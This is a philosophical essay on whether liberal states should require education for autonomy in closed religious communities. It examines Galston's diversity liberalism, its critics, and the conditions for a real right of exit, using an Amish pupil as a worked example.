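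Franklin-Hall prefers to argue that a neutral upbringing is impossible. He begins with moral education, which Clayton says parents must provide. A boy who is told to share his toys fairly will soon ask why he should if he doesn't want to. His parents might say that God commands it, that unfair people end up unhappy, or that everyone has equal dignity. Each answer belongs to a view of morality that some reasonable people reject. The parents could instead say that people disagree about the reason but that nobody can reasonably reject the rule. Franklin-Hall thinks that a teenager might understand this but a small child will not.

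A critic could say that this commits parents only to a partial doctrine about justice, not to any view about sex, worship or ambition. Franklin-Hall answers that the source of morality is the central question in most religions. This seems right, and it is awkward for Clayton. But the parents' answer to that question can be simple and provisional. Telling a four-year-old that hitting hurts people doesn't commit the child to a moral theory, and the child can later fit the rule against hitting into almost any faith.

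Franklin-Hall's other argument is that children absorb values nobody teaches them, and come to care about things long before they have opinions about them. He has seen preschool children take an interest in the relative size of their Manhattan apartments, because adults remark on such things when they visit. If parents say nothing about money or God, their daughter will pick up attitudes to both from her friends and the surrounding culture. Clayton can reply that the parents did not intend this, but they could foresee it, and they are responsible for a child in a way that a government is not responsible for the opinions of adult citizens. Their daughter might one day object to the values she absorbed while her parents stayed silent, just as she might object to a Catholic childhood. If every upbringing is open to reasonable objection, Franklin-Hall concludes, then raising a child in a faith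 does not wrong her merely because she may come to reject it.

He has shown that silence is not neutral. But Clayton claims that some upbringings make reflection more painful than others, which can be true even if no upbringing is neutral. A woman who drifts into materialism because her parents never discussed money can probably give it up without feeling that she has betrayed them, whereas someone who leaves the church in which her whole family had her baptised, taught and confirmed often feels that she has. If that is so, parents have a reason to tie their children less closely to their religion, though hardly a reason to give up religious upbringing altogether.

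Clayton also appeals to independence, comparing enrolment with genetic design. He thinks parents who chose a child's genes according to their own idea of a good life would violate her autonomy, even if she grew up able to reason and had plenty of options, because other people would have chosen her motives and abilities. He would rather these came from chance or from her own nature as it unfolds. Franklin-Hall finds some force in this but points out that many people would rather owe their character to loving parents than to blind luck. He also thinks people object to genetic design partly because it treats a child as an artefact, whereas parents who teach a faith by living it alongside her have to deal with her as a person who can argue, lose interest or refuse.

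## Galston's case for tolerating closed communities, from 1995

William Galston wants the state to justify interfering with a religious upbringing, whereas Clayton wants parents to justify one to the adult their child will become. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), which he later revised as a chapter of *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston argued that liberals had given autonomy a role that should have gone to diversity.

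Galston, an academic, was also issues director for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign in the 1980s and later advised President Clinton on domestic policy. At a 2002 forum, transcribed as the Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom*, he recalled that angry Christians entered politics during the Mondale years to oppose what they saw as the Democratic Party's secularism. He wanted a defence of liberal democracy that religious and non-religious citizens could both accept.

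### The Reformation and the Enlightenment

Galston traces his two concepts to different periods of European history. After the Reformation divided western Christianity, Catholics and Protestants fought for generations and only gradually found ways to live under one government without agreeing about God. A review of the book in The Christian Century said liberalism of this kind is valuable for "its ability to keep citizens from killing each other". Enlightenment thinkers were more ambitious and wanted people to use their own reason to free themselves from inherited authority. Some of their successors, such as Mill, wanted the state to help.

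Both kinds of liberal would stop a government from jailing heretics. They disagree about a group like the Amish, who leave their neighbours in peace but do not teach their children to question the faith. Reformation liberals have no complaint against them, while Enlightenment liberals worry about the children.

Galston sides with the Reformation. Green quotes him as writing, "Properly understood, liberalism is about the protection of legitimate diversity." Galston objects that a state that promotes autonomy makes its citizens more alike. It might contain Catholics, Jews and atheists, but it would want them to hold their beliefs in the same way, as views they had examined and might revise, so communities built on obedience or tradition would have to change or shrink.

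An autonomy liberal could answer that a reflective Catholic and a reflective atheist still disagree about nearly everything, so the state would lose only one kind of difference. Galston would say this difference matters most to the communities concerned. His objection is weaker against Brighouse, whose lessons would leave an obedient girl free to stay obedient.

Galston still expects the state to do a good deal for children. *Liberal Pluralism* calls for a "parsimonious but vigorous system of education" that teaches tolerance and prepares children to take part in a liberal economy, society and political system. In one of its chapters, *Parents, Government, and Children* (2002), Galston accepts that the state may require schooling up to the mid-teens and regulate some of its basic features. He writes that somebody must "secure" the conditions for children's normal development, "foster" their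 ability to contribute to the economy and society, and "recognize" their growing capacity for independent judgement.

The choice of verbs seems deliberate. A state that recognises a child's judgement gives it more weight as she matures, for instance by listening to her at sixteen when it would not have at six, but it does not have to produce that judgement in her. A child who never learned to read would have a claim on Galston's state, but one who could read well and had never heard anyone question her church probably would not.

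### Three supports for limited government

Galston told the forum that as a young man he admired Aristotle above all other philosophers. Aristotle held that one way of life is best for human beings, and that the political community is the highest form of association and rightly directs all the others. Galston came to doubt both claims, and his doubts became two of the three supports for his theory.

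The first is value pluralism, which he takes from Isaiah Berlin. Galston insists that this is not relativism, since some things are objectively bad, and he allows a state to act against the great evils of human life. Above that minimum, no single ranking of goods is right for everyone. A father who wants his son to farm and pray and one who wants his to question everything may both be aiming at something good. In a 2003 lecture, Galston concluded that a policy is illegitimate on its face if it "relies upon, promotes, or commands" a single conception of human good.

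Galston answers Aristotle's other claim with political pluralism, the view that individuals, parents, churches, voluntary associations and the state each have authority of their own, and that none is supreme in everything. On this view, the Catholic Church may refuse to ordain women, although a business may not refuse to promote them. Galston also agreed with the Supreme Court's decision that the Boy Scouts could exclude a gay man, though he hoped boycotts would persuade the organisation to change its policy. He says that the law regulates families but did not create them, just as environmental laws did not create air and water.

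If that is right, parents' authority does not come from the state. But the state has authority too, so this does not settle who should decide whether a fourteen-year-old girl stays in school. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher who spoke at the same forum, pointed out that no liberal thinks the government should control everything. In his view, Galston differs from other liberals in degree. Galston puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the state to intervene, and thinks they will seldom meet it.

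The third support is expressive liberty. In *Three Sources of Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston defines it as the absence of constraints imposed by others that make it impossible or significantly harder for people to live by their deepest beliefs. His example is the Inquisition, which forced Jews in Spain and Portugal to give up their religious practices or suffer persecution.

### Convictions a person did not choose

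Most of those Jews had not chosen to be Jewish. They were born into an identity whose commandments, as they understood them, were binding whether or not anyone accepted them. The Inquisition still wronged them, and we can see this without knowing how carefully they had examined their faith. Galston uses the case to show that people can have a strong claim to live by convictions they never chose.

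Bolagnos, Dumitru and colleagues (2006) questioned Galston about his views in the dialogue *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston*. In her introduction, Geneviève Rousselière distinguishes expressive liberty from autonomy. Expressive liberty concerns how a belief relates to the life a person leads, while autonomy also concerns how the belief relates to its source. A monk who entered the monastery because his family expected it, and never thought of doing anything else, has expressive liberty if he can live as a monk. An autonomy liberal would also want to know whether he could have considered another life.

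This makes expressive liberty a good defence against persecution but less helpful on upbringing. A small child has no deep convictions yet, so the expressive liberty at stake in her schooling is mostly her parents'. Even if they raised her so that she could never doubt the convictions they gave her, she would have full expressive liberty as an adult as long as nobody stopped her from living by them. The same would be true of an artificial person whose maker built in its loyalty. Galston needs some other principle to object to how someone's convictions were formed.

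### Three sets of interests

Galston finds that principle in the child's own interests. *Parents, Government, and Children* (2012), an article with the same title as the chapter, follows Mill in dividing the claims on a child's education into the child's developmental interests, the state's civic interests, and the parents' expressive interests. A good policy has to coordinate all three.

In the dispute over the fourteen-year-old, the state could argue that she needs to earn a living and that it needs informed voters. Her parents could reply that passing on their faith is part of living by it. Galston also gives their reply weight for a political reason, observing that illiberal governments typically try to separate children from their parents in order to replace many family traditions with one official culture.

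He also doubts that the girl has a right to an open future. He thinks the language of rights is inadequate for describing what children may claim and what adults owe them, and that parents' convictions may properly affect, within limits, what their children learn. Much like Millum, he would replace the right with an account of the child's interests. But an interest can be outweighed, whereas a right sets a minimum that others may not bargain away, so the child's protection under Galston's view depends heavily on the limits he places on parents.

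Galston names three limits on parents' authority. The first is "the separateness of each child's existence", which means parents may not treat a child as an extension of themselves. The second is "the fact of human diversity". Galston presumably means that a child may differ from her parents in temperament and talents, so a life that suits them may not suit her. The third is "the requisites of civil order", which would rule out, for example, raising a child to overthrow the government by force. *Liberal Pluralism* also denies that parents may teach their children to be servile.

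With these limits, Galston concedes more to autonomy liberals than his general position suggests. Callan argued that every child should learn about alternatives because children are separate people, and Brighouse because some children do not suit their parents' way of life. Galston accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and it is not obvious how he can avoid it. If nobody can tell in advance which children will not fit, a parent who respects human diversity has a reason to prepare every child for that possibility.

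The ban on servility raises the same problem. If Galston means servility in Callan's sense, a closed community may have to teach its children enough about other ways of life to compare them with their own. He could mean something narrower, closer to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who does not see that she is her husband's equal. A church could then comply with the ban by teaching its daughters that they matter as much as their fathers and husbands, without telling them anything about other faiths. The narrower meaning fits the rest of his theory better, especially since he thought the state and the media had become a greater danger than parents.

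### Leading other people's lives

Green objects that Galston stretches the freedom to lead one's own life into a freedom to lead other people's. The objection draws on Galston's own reply to the philosopher John Gray, in which he argues that people may choose narrow or unfree lives but may not force others to join them, and asks why one person should serve "simply as a means" to another's well-being. Green asks Galston the same question about children, arguing that believing abstinence is the only acceptable form of birth control is different from keeping others from learning about the alternatives, and that deciding on circumcision for oneself is different from deciding on it for a baby.

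In the 2005 dialogue, Galston told the philosopher Roberto Merrill that male circumcision was an easy case. For Jews it symbolises a covenant, and in his view it does not impede normal functioning, imply subordination to other people or cause significant pain. Cutting girls troubled him more on all these counts, but he noted that both the practices and their meaning vary widely and said he was "not sure what to think". His uncertainty is hard to defend, because cutting that permanently damages a girl's body fails his own test of normal functioning, whatever it means to the people who do it.

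None of his tests depends on whether the child agreed. That is reasonable for an infant, who cannot agree to anything and needs somebody to decide for her. Green's objection becomes stronger as the child grows. A girl of fourteen can have views about her education, and if her parents overrule them for the sake of their own convictions, they are leading her life for her. Galston can reply that the state should recognise her growing judgement, but that would help only a girl who already wants something different.

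Stephen Macedo pointed out a related ambiguity in his review of *Liberal Pluralism* for *The American Prospect*. Diversity in education can mean that each child's schooling suits that child, or that schools reflect the different values of parents. Galston appeals to both meanings as if they supported the same policy. The two meanings do so only when parents want to develop their child's individuality, and many of the parents he wants to protect do not.

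Suppose a community of two hundred families raises all its sons to be farmers, while boys in the next town enter fifty occupations. Protecting the community adds one more way of life to the region, but a boy in the community with a gift for music will probably become a farmer. Someone who values diversity because it lets people find lives that suit them would be unsure whether protecting the community was a gain.

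### Whether value pluralism favours liberty

Galston's philosophical critics mostly attack the step from value pluralism to toleration. Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, made this objection most bluntly in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* (2009). He praised Galston for developing the argument "with exemplary clarity" and then wrote, "He is wrong." Arneson denied that value pluralism creates any presumption in favour of liberty, so he saw no point in asking how far the presumption extends or what might outweigh it.

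If a monk's life and a merchant's life are both good and neither is better, a government that steers everyone into commerce has not pushed anyone into a worse life. We may still think it has wronged the people who wanted to be monks, but the reason must be that people should be free to choose or to live by their convictions. Value pluralism does not supply that reason, because it implies only that both lives are good.

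At the forum, Wolterstorff raised a similar problem about Galston's limits. Galston lets the state restrict expressive liberty for the sake of civic unity and individual security. Most people would also let it stop landowners from draining wetlands, though draining them threatens neither. Wolterstorff asked why a value pluralist who can accept all these restrictions should not allow only as much expressive liberty as is compatible with making everyone autonomous. He sympathised with Galston's politics and opposed a state that cultivates autonomy. But he thought value pluralism could not rule out such a state, and that liberals would have to argue about these cases more or less one at a time.

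Galston gave a more modest account of value pluralism's role, comparing it to estoppel, a legal rule that prevents a party from relying on a certain claim. If value pluralism is true, a government may not justify a policy with an argument that requires pluralism to be false. In 2005 he told Bolagnos and colleagues that there was "no direct road" from value pluralism to tolerance, although he thought the ban on such arguments took liberals part of the way. He had also admitted at the forum that he had no proof of value pluralism and might not have succeeded in deriving particular policies from so abstract a theory.

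The estoppel argument is sound, but it only rules out requiring autonomy on the ground that an examined life is always better than an unexamined one. Most of the better arguments for education in autonomy do not rely on that claim. Brighouse and Schouten are concerned with the child who cannot live well as her parents do, Gutmann with citizens who must govern together, and Callan with parents who keep a grown child subject to their judgement. A value pluralist can accept all of these arguments, so value pluralism mainly defeats the ones that already looked weakest.

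The presumption against intervention may still be right for other reasons. Green observes that most plausible theories support some presumption against coercion. Even a utilitarian can hold one, and Mill, a utilitarian, argued for tolerating Mormon polygamy. But nearly everyone accepts such a presumption and also thinks a good enough reason can overcome it, and autonomy liberals believe a child's interests are such a reason.

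Wolterstorff also questioned who would accept Galston's premise of value pluralism. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that a right relationship with God is the highest good for every human being, and they would have to give up that belief to accept the premise. Galston cited surveys by the sociologist Alan Wolfe and others suggesting that 70 to 80 per cent of Americans, including many regular churchgoers, think there are many paths to God. Wolterstorff doubted that these people would also agree that for some human beings God is not the highest good. He is surely right that the two claims are different, and members of closed communities are among the least likely to agree with either, so Galston defends them with a premise they would reject.

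### Whether citizens have to be made

Macedo's main concern is political. He doubts that families and churches will reliably produce the virtues a free society needs. Galston concedes much of this. In the 2002 version of *Two Concepts of Liberalism*, he writes that liberal democratic citizens "are made, not born", and that Macedo is right to warn against complacency. Galston doubts only that every association must resemble a small democracy to help make such citizens.

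Galston's favourite evidence is the history of American Catholics. In the nineteenth century, Protestants feared that Catholic immigrants could never become good democrats because they belonged to a hierarchical church whose popes condemned liberal democracy. Galston grants some truth in the charge. Yet the immigrants and their descendants became loyal citizens who were unusually good at local politics. In a 1999 article, Galston cites research by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady to add that Protestant fundamentalist churches teach political skills to people with little money or schooling.

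Macedo replied at the forum that there was something "quietly paradoxical" about Galston's confidence that American institutions would assimilate newcomers. In Macedo's view, this meant that Galston wanted assimilation too, and that they disagreed about how to achieve it. Many nineteenth-century Americans thought that Catholics could be assimilated and wanted them in public schools for that reason. When Galston mentioned research suggesting that Catholic schools now produce better citizens than public ones, Macedo said the case was too easy because it involved no conflict between diversity and civic values. He thought there was some evidence, though thin, that evangelical schools encourage intolerance.

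Galston's evidence about closed communities has a similar limitation. A church that organises voters and teaches its members to run meetings constantly deals with the outside world. Its success in training citizens is weak evidence about a group that avoids politics and keeps its children away from outsiders. But a small group that avoids politics may do democracy little harm. On Macedo's argument, the state has more reason to worry about a large, politically active movement than about the Amish, even though an Amish child may know less about other ways of life.

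Galston also warns that the more a state wants its citizens to put public life first, the more it must weaken their private attachments. He retells Rousseau's story of a Spartan mother with five sons in the army. When a slave tells her that all five are dead, she rebukes him for telling her something she did not ask. When he says that Sparta has won, she runs to the temple to thank the gods. Macedo does not want citizens to be this devoted to the state, but Galston's point also holds for smaller demands. A state that asks only for tolerance and obedience to law can leave most families alone.

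Macedo is more persuasive about the rule Galston wants to adopt. Galston calls for the "maximum feasible accommodation" of diversity, modelled on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a federal law that required courts to be sceptical of any law that burdened religious practice, even unintentionally. Galston would extend this protection to groups with non-religious convictions. Macedo objects that almost every general law burdens somebody. Zoning rules burden a church that wants to expand, and science lessons burden parents who reject evolution. If every such group could demand an exemption unless the state had a compelling reason to refuse, elected legislatures would struggle to govern. Macedo also finds it odd that a pluralist, who says that many values count on both sides of a dispute, should put "a heavy thumb" on one side of the scales.

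Galston thought this overstated what the law would do. Melissa Rogers of the Pew Forum pointed out from the audience that the act exempted objectors from a law but left that law in force for everyone else. Galston cited *Mozert* as a case where his presumption makes a difference. He thought the Tennessee schools should have let the children use other readers, since this would not have endangered civil order. He also distinguished tolerating a group from supporting it. In his view, the government could not order Bob Jones University to abandon its views on racial separation, but it was right to deny the university a tax exemption.

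Galston's answer on *Mozert* depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The children's interests were uncertain, and so was the effect of the readers on their future conduct as citizens. That uncertainty favours the parents if the state has to prove its case, and the school if the parents have to show why their child should miss a lesson that others attend. His reasons for placing the burden on the state are good when adults want to be left alone, but weaker when a child who had no part in the decision bears the risk of a mistake.

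### Weinstock's case for autonomy

Daniel Weinstock, a Canadian philosopher, argues in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* that value pluralism favours autonomy, whereas other critics say it is neutral between autonomy and diversity. Value pluralists think their theory is true, he reasons, so if it is generally better to believe what is true, they should want other people to become pluralists too. Yet the groups that Galston wants to tolerate usually teach that theirs is the only right way to live, and Galston's own theory implies that they are mistaken about value.

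Galston answered an earlier version of this argument in *Liberal Pluralism*, where he wrote that truth is only one good among many and that some valuable ways of life may depend on illusion. Weinstock replies that this is the view of a philosopher studying religious people from outside. Believers care about truth as much as anyone, he says, and would be offended to hear their faith called a useful error. He adds that we should weigh the harm illusions do as well as the virtues they support, since people who think they alone possess the truth have often tried to impose it on others.

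A defender of the Amish might say that they need not deny value pluralism, since they may recognise that other lives are good but feel that, being who they are, they have "no choice" but to live as Amish. Weinstock considers whether this could mean that their upbringing has made their values as fixed as their height. But people convert, and someone whose values were fixed in this way could never tell whether those values were worth holding.

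More plausibly, a person's upbringing inclines her strongly towards certain values without fixing them. Weinstock mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose parents were active in the Montreal labour movement, and who noticed that he had spent his career defending values close to theirs. Such a person could change her mind, but only with a great deal of evidence. Or she may have decided to treat other lives as closed to her, like someone who takes a binding vow. On either reading she exercises some autonomy, and Weinstock concludes that "some degree of autonomy is a necessary condition of valuing anything at all".

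This works only because Weinstock's standard for autonomy is so low. He counts a woman as autonomous if she stays in her community all her life and never seriously considers leaving, provided she would reconsider if she had sufficient reason. Galston could accept autonomy in this sense and give up very little. In the 2005 dialogue he said that most theorists use the word for highly developed powers of reflection and self-criticism. He called this the outlook of Socrates and Mill, and said the state had no business promoting it. They still disagree about how to treat a community that keeps its children from learning anything that might make them reconsider, though Galston agrees that the state must prevent isolation so complete that it amounts to brainwashing.

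Weinstock also questions whether groups differ because they hold different values. He imagines an island called Homogenea, where everyone has the same ancestry, language and religion. The islanders disagree about whether men should wear religious headdress in public, because some put piety first and others put civic life first. The legislature bans the headdress in schools, and the courts uphold the ban. Some of the pious then start their own church. A hundred years later, its members go back to court and win an exemption because the headdress has become central to a separate religion.

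The conflict of values existed from the start, but only the later dispute involved a distinct group asking for tolerance. Weinstock infers that such claims rest more on identity and tradition than on values. He suggests that after another thousand years, both sides might have forgotten why they disagreed, and the group would still want its exemption.

Galston can accommodate much of this, because expressive liberty protects convictions about what gives life meaning, and an inherited identity, such as the Jewish identity in his own example, can matter as much as a reasoned ranking of goods. But the fable weakens the link between value pluralism and closed communities. If history and habit hold a community together, its disappearance need not remove any value from the world, since people elsewhere may live by the same values under other names. The loss would fall on its members, including parents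 who want to pass on their way of life and children who may or may not want it. Value pluralism gives no reason to favor the parents.

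## Whether a real right to leave requires autonomy, from 2002

Galston defends tolerance by appeal to value pluralism, and also on the ground that members of a closed community may leave it. A right of exit can be only a formal freedom to leave a group, or it can include the real means to do so. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston insists on the real means, and several critics think this commits him to the education for autonomy that he opposes.

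### Why tolerance depends on exit

Liberals who tolerate a church with unequal rules have to explain why the state should allow rules it would forbid in a business. They usually answer that nobody has to stay. As Weinstock describes their view, the state has no wrong to correct as long as people can leave a way of life that limits their rights. Autonomy liberals also rely on the right to leave. Ben-Porath (2010) quotes the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*. Okin held that any liberal defence of group rights must let the individual's right to leave override the group's rights.

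Galston also has his own reason, which comes from his reply to John Gray. As Green reports it, Galston took Berlin's central ideal to be freedom from imprisonment, including imprisonment in a way of life one cannot accept. Diversity is good for people partly because it lets them find a life that suits them. A group that stops a woman who has lost her faith from leaving defeats that purpose, so it can't defend itself by appealing to the value of diversity.

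The appeal to exit works best for groups that people join as adults. Jones, in *Crowder's Value Pluralism*, contrasts a cricket club with a religious community. A man who joins one club and switches to another when he moves house has plainly chosen both. A woman born into a faith never joined it, so the main sign that she belongs voluntarily is that she stays when she could go. But she may be staying only because leaving would mean losing her home and family, so her staying shows consent only if she had a real chance of leaving.

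A merely formal right of exit means that no law or violence keeps a woman in her community. This right has some value, since a woman who walks out of an Amish farmhouse can expect the police to protect her. A blog post from Econlib (2010) argues that Amish women are just as free as other American women because the Amish do not use threats of violence to keep them, even though few leave and Amish marriage is extremely patriarchal. But a woman who could not speak the country's language and had never heard of any other way to live would have the same formal right, and we could learn nothing from her staying about whether she accepted her life.

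A real right of exit cannot guarantee that people leave without losing anything. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without loss would not be a culture. Parents will grieve and old friends will stop visiting, and a state could hardly prevent this without controlling people's affections. It can do more about the hardships people face because their group has withheld property, skills or information.

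### Galston's four conditions

Galston lists four conditions for a real right of exit, and each has consequences for schools.

1. Members must know that there are alternatives to the life they are living. A school would have to teach children something about how other people live, though ordinary lessons in geography and history might be enough.
2. They must be able to assess those alternatives if they come to want to. A school would have to describe other ways of life in enough detail for pupils to compare them, and give pupils practice in weighing reasons.
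3. They must be free from brainwashing and from similar kinds of pressure that do not use physical force. This mostly tells a school what not to do. It may not cut pupils off from everyone outside the group, or terrify them so that they cannot think about leaving.
4. They must be fit to take part effectively in at least some other way of life. A school would have to teach the country's language, arithmetic and some skills that people outside the group will pay for.

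Schools alone cannot secure a right of exit. In the 2005 dialogue with Bolagnos and colleagues, Galston said that some arrangements in effect nullify the right, such as communal property that stays with the community when a member leaves. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group, own their farms in common as a matter of faith, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets. Galston thinks the state has a duty to prevent such arrangements, which is a large intervention for someone who usually puts the burden of proof on the state. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev, another diversity liberal, would ask less of the Hutterites. He suggests that they set aside a small fund to give each departing member a few thousand dollars.

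### Kukathas on free association

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects conditions like these. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a society of many separate groups under a minimal state. According to Macedo's summary in *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice*, that state would require each group to respect other people's liberty and property and to let its own members leave. The group would not have to treat its members equally or prepare them to live anywhere else.

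Kukathas bases this on freedom of association and freedom of conscience. He gives the example of Fatima, the wife of a Malay fisherman, who has never thought of living differently. He thinks she is free in the sense that matters if nobody forces her to live against her conscience, even if she has never examined her life. He also argues that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving, just as a banker is free to resign even if it means losing an enormous bonus. But he accepts that people who leave need somewhere to go. Ben-Porath quotes him as saying that substantive freedom to leave depends on "a wider society that is open to individuals wishing to leave". Galston made a similar point about countries in 2005, saying that states have a collective duty to ensure that dissenting emigrants can settle somewhere.

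This position is consistent, and Kukathas has openly accepted that it may protect communities that leave their children unschooled and illiterate. Macedo doubts that many people attracted to the theory would follow it that far. He asks Domenico Melidoro, an Italian philosopher sympathetic to Kukathas, whether parents may send their children to work in factories instead of school, and expects him to say no. Anyone who says no needs an account of what children are owed, which freedom of association does not supply.

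Freedom of association is a poor basis for authority over a child because she has not chosen to associate with anyone. At six she cannot leave, and if she walks out at twelve, the police will probably take her home. She gets a usable right of exit only when most of her upbringing is over, and if that upbringing has left her without the means to leave, she has never had a real chance to. Kukathas can rightly say that she is no worse off than many people who are born poor or in remote places, but most liberals think the state owes those children an education as well.

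### Okin on who is able to leave

Okin attacked the theories of Galston and Kukathas in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) because both write as if all members of a group could leave equally easily. She argued that in many traditional groups, girls and women have more reason to leave than men and less ability to do so.

1. A liberal may tolerate rules that treat some members badly only if those members can leave.
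2. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and with less say in the matter, and grow up learning to defer to men.
3. Less schooling makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere, early marriage brings children whom a mother cannot easily take with her or leave behind, and a habit of deference makes it harder even to consider going.
4. So the members whom the rules treat worst are often the least able to leave.
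5. Therefore a right of exit that ignores these differences cannot justify tolerating the rules.

The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect that Ben-Porath discusses, shows how sharply exit can differ for boys and girls. Polygamy required fewer young men than young women, so the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent some boys away, while others left by choice. Many of these "lost boys" became unemployed and abused drugs. Ben-Porath also describes Teresa, who had a baby at seventeen, apparently by a relative twice her age. The sect made leaving easy for some boys, even forcing them out, but Teresa would have had to leave as a teenage mother.

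The argument applies only partly to the Amish. Amish girls and boys finish the same eight grades, so unequal schooling is not the problem. The other two mechanisms are more relevant, because an Amish girl prepares for marriage and housework in a community where men hold authority.

Okin also thought that exit is often the wrong remedy, because a woman may love her family and her religion and want the group to treat her fairly, not to lose everyone she knows. Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar whom Ben-Porath quotes, complains that relying on exit puts the heaviest burden on the most vulnerable members and leaves those who abuse them undisturbed. But the ability to leave may help women who stay. Okin had argued in 1989 that the spouse who can more easily leave a marriage has more power within it. Elders who know that their daughters could manage elsewhere have a similar reason to listen to them.

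Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, objects that theorists treat exit and state intervention as the only choices because they overlook how the state contributes to women's vulnerability. For example, a state that lets a girl marry at sixteen with her parents' consent helps make it harder for her to leave. The state could raise the marriage age for everybody without singling out any group or telling its members what to believe.

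### Schooling or help for adults

The Dutch philosophers of education Ben Spiecker, Doret de Ruyter and Jan Steutel applied the argument to schools in *Taking the Right to Exit Seriously* (2006). Schinkel takes the distinction between autonomy liberals and diversity liberals from this article. They argue that a liberal who takes exit seriously must accept consequences for education. A state can stop a group from physically holding someone on the day she asks to leave, but it cannot make up for years of missed schooling that day. If the right to exit is the reason for tolerating a group, the state has to care what the group's children learn long before any of them wants to leave.

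Ben-Porath accepts a right of exit but rejects this conclusion. She thinks compulsory education for autonomy intrudes too far on closed communities, and the state should help adults instead. She proposes "entrance paths" into the wider society, like the services that help immigrants. Wisconsin could have exempted the Amish from high school and created a fund to educate adults who had left school early and later struggled to find work. Community colleges could work with associations of former members, and courts could grant legal independence to runaway teenagers, as Utah and 13 other states allow. She would also have the public pay for a fund like Spinner-Halev's, because the Hutterites already lose a member when someone leaves, while the wider society gains one.

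These measures would help people who have decided to leave and would burden parents very little, but they would do less for someone who has never been able to consider leaving. Ben-Porath cites Franky, a teenager who stopped believing Jeffs's teachings and left the polygamous sect, as evidence that people without much education for autonomy can still leave. But because Franky got out, we can learn little from his case about members who had similar doubts and could not make sense of them, just as the Supreme Court could learn little about Amish people who left from the employment record of those who stayed. Entrance paths can meet much of Galston's fitness condition, though later than a school would. They leave the ability to assess alternatives to chance.

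### An Amish pupil after eighth grade

Suppose Ruth, an Old Order Amish girl of fourteen, has just finished eight grades at a school run by Amish parents. She speaks English, helps at a market stall and has not been baptised. We can give her 0 for each of Galston's conditions that she does not meet, 1 for each she partly meets and 2 for each she meets.

| Condition | Score | Reason | Further schooling it would require |
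|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that alternatives exist | 2 | She meets outsiders every week and knows that they have other jobs and churches | None |
| Being able to assess them | 1 | She reads and reasons well about practical matters, but knows other lives mostly from the outside | Lessons on how other people live and why, with practice in comparing reasons |
| Freedom from brainwashing | 2 | Her family presses her to stay, but she can talk to outsiders, and baptism is a decision for later | None |
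| Fitness for another way of life | 1 | She can keep house, look after children and serve customers, but has no high school diploma | Practical lessons on work and money, and a route to an equivalent diploma |

Ruth scores six out of eight, but the total is misleading because she needs all four conditions and scores low on two. Knowing that nurses exist does not make up for being unable to judge whether she would like to be one.

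The Amish custom of *rumspringa* makes the later decision to join the church more of a choice, but it does little to raise Ruth's score for assessing alternatives. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) describes how Amish teenagers are free from church rules from the age of sixteen and have a year or more to "run around", with access to cars, alcohol and rock music. Going to parties will not teach Ruth much about life as a nurse or a Methodist, and Econlib notes that parents watch girls closely even in this period.

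The missing lessons would not take two years of high school. The Pennsylvania compromise that Wisconsin rejected gave Amish teenagers three hours of class a week. Over two school years of 36 weeks, that comes to 216 hours, about a tenth of what a pupil gets at thirty hours a week. That would probably be enough for Ruth to learn how people in several other ways of life see their own lives, and how to apply for a job and study for a diploma. An Amish teacher could cover the practical part. It is harder to leave the comparison of ways of life to a teacher who has never studied the alternatives, but the state could set an examination like Mill's and let the community decide who prepares pupils for it.

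Under Galston's conditions, Ruth's teacher could tell her that the Amish way is the right one, as long as Ruth also learned what other people believe and why. Ruth would not have to sit among worldly classmates, study chemistry or hear her religion presented neutrally alongside others. She would need to be fit for some other way of life, but she would not need the widest choice of careers, so the Amish child whom Justice Douglas imagined becoming an oceanographer could not object on this ground.

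After the same number of years in school, a boy trained as a carpenter might score 2 for fitness. A boy taught only in a language that nobody outside his community spoke would score 0, even if he stayed until eighteen. Galston's conditions therefore give the state a better reason to regulate what a school teaches than to insist on a particular leaving age.

### How close Galston comes to autonomy liberalism

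In the 2005 dialogue, Roberto Merrill asked whether people must be autonomous before they can really leave a group, and whether the state must then educate them for autonomy. Weinstock pressed the same point. He thought Galston's conditions would involve the state "massively" in education, and told Galston, "you may be closer to autonomy liberalism than you let on."

Galston replied that his conditions serve two minimum criteria. His "anti-imprisonment" criterion requires that anyone who wants to leave be physically, economically and logistically able to. His "anti-brainwashing" criterion requires that education and culture not "eradicate any meaningful capacity to choose". He agreed that this goes beyond freedom from interference but said it requires far less than autonomy in his demanding sense.

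That is a good reply to Meira Levinson, who wants schools to form a reflective character, but a weaker one to Brighouse, who wants schools only to teach skills that pupils need not use. Galston's second condition requires much the same skills, because Ruth cannot judge whether another life would be better for her without comparing it with her own.

Galston might stress that members need this ability only if they come to want it. But Brighouse's point about children who do not fit applies here too. Nobody can tell in advance who will need the ability, so schools would have to teach it to every child.

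The two criteria of 2005 are weaker than the four conditions, because a school can avoid eradicating a capacity without developing it. Ruth meets or nearly meets both criteria without the lessons on other ways of life, because she can physically leave, can find some work and has not been brainwashed. If Galston means to require only these two criteria, he is still clearly a diversity liberal, but he no longer requires members to be able to assess the alternatives, and he would have less reason to treat a decision to stay as considered.

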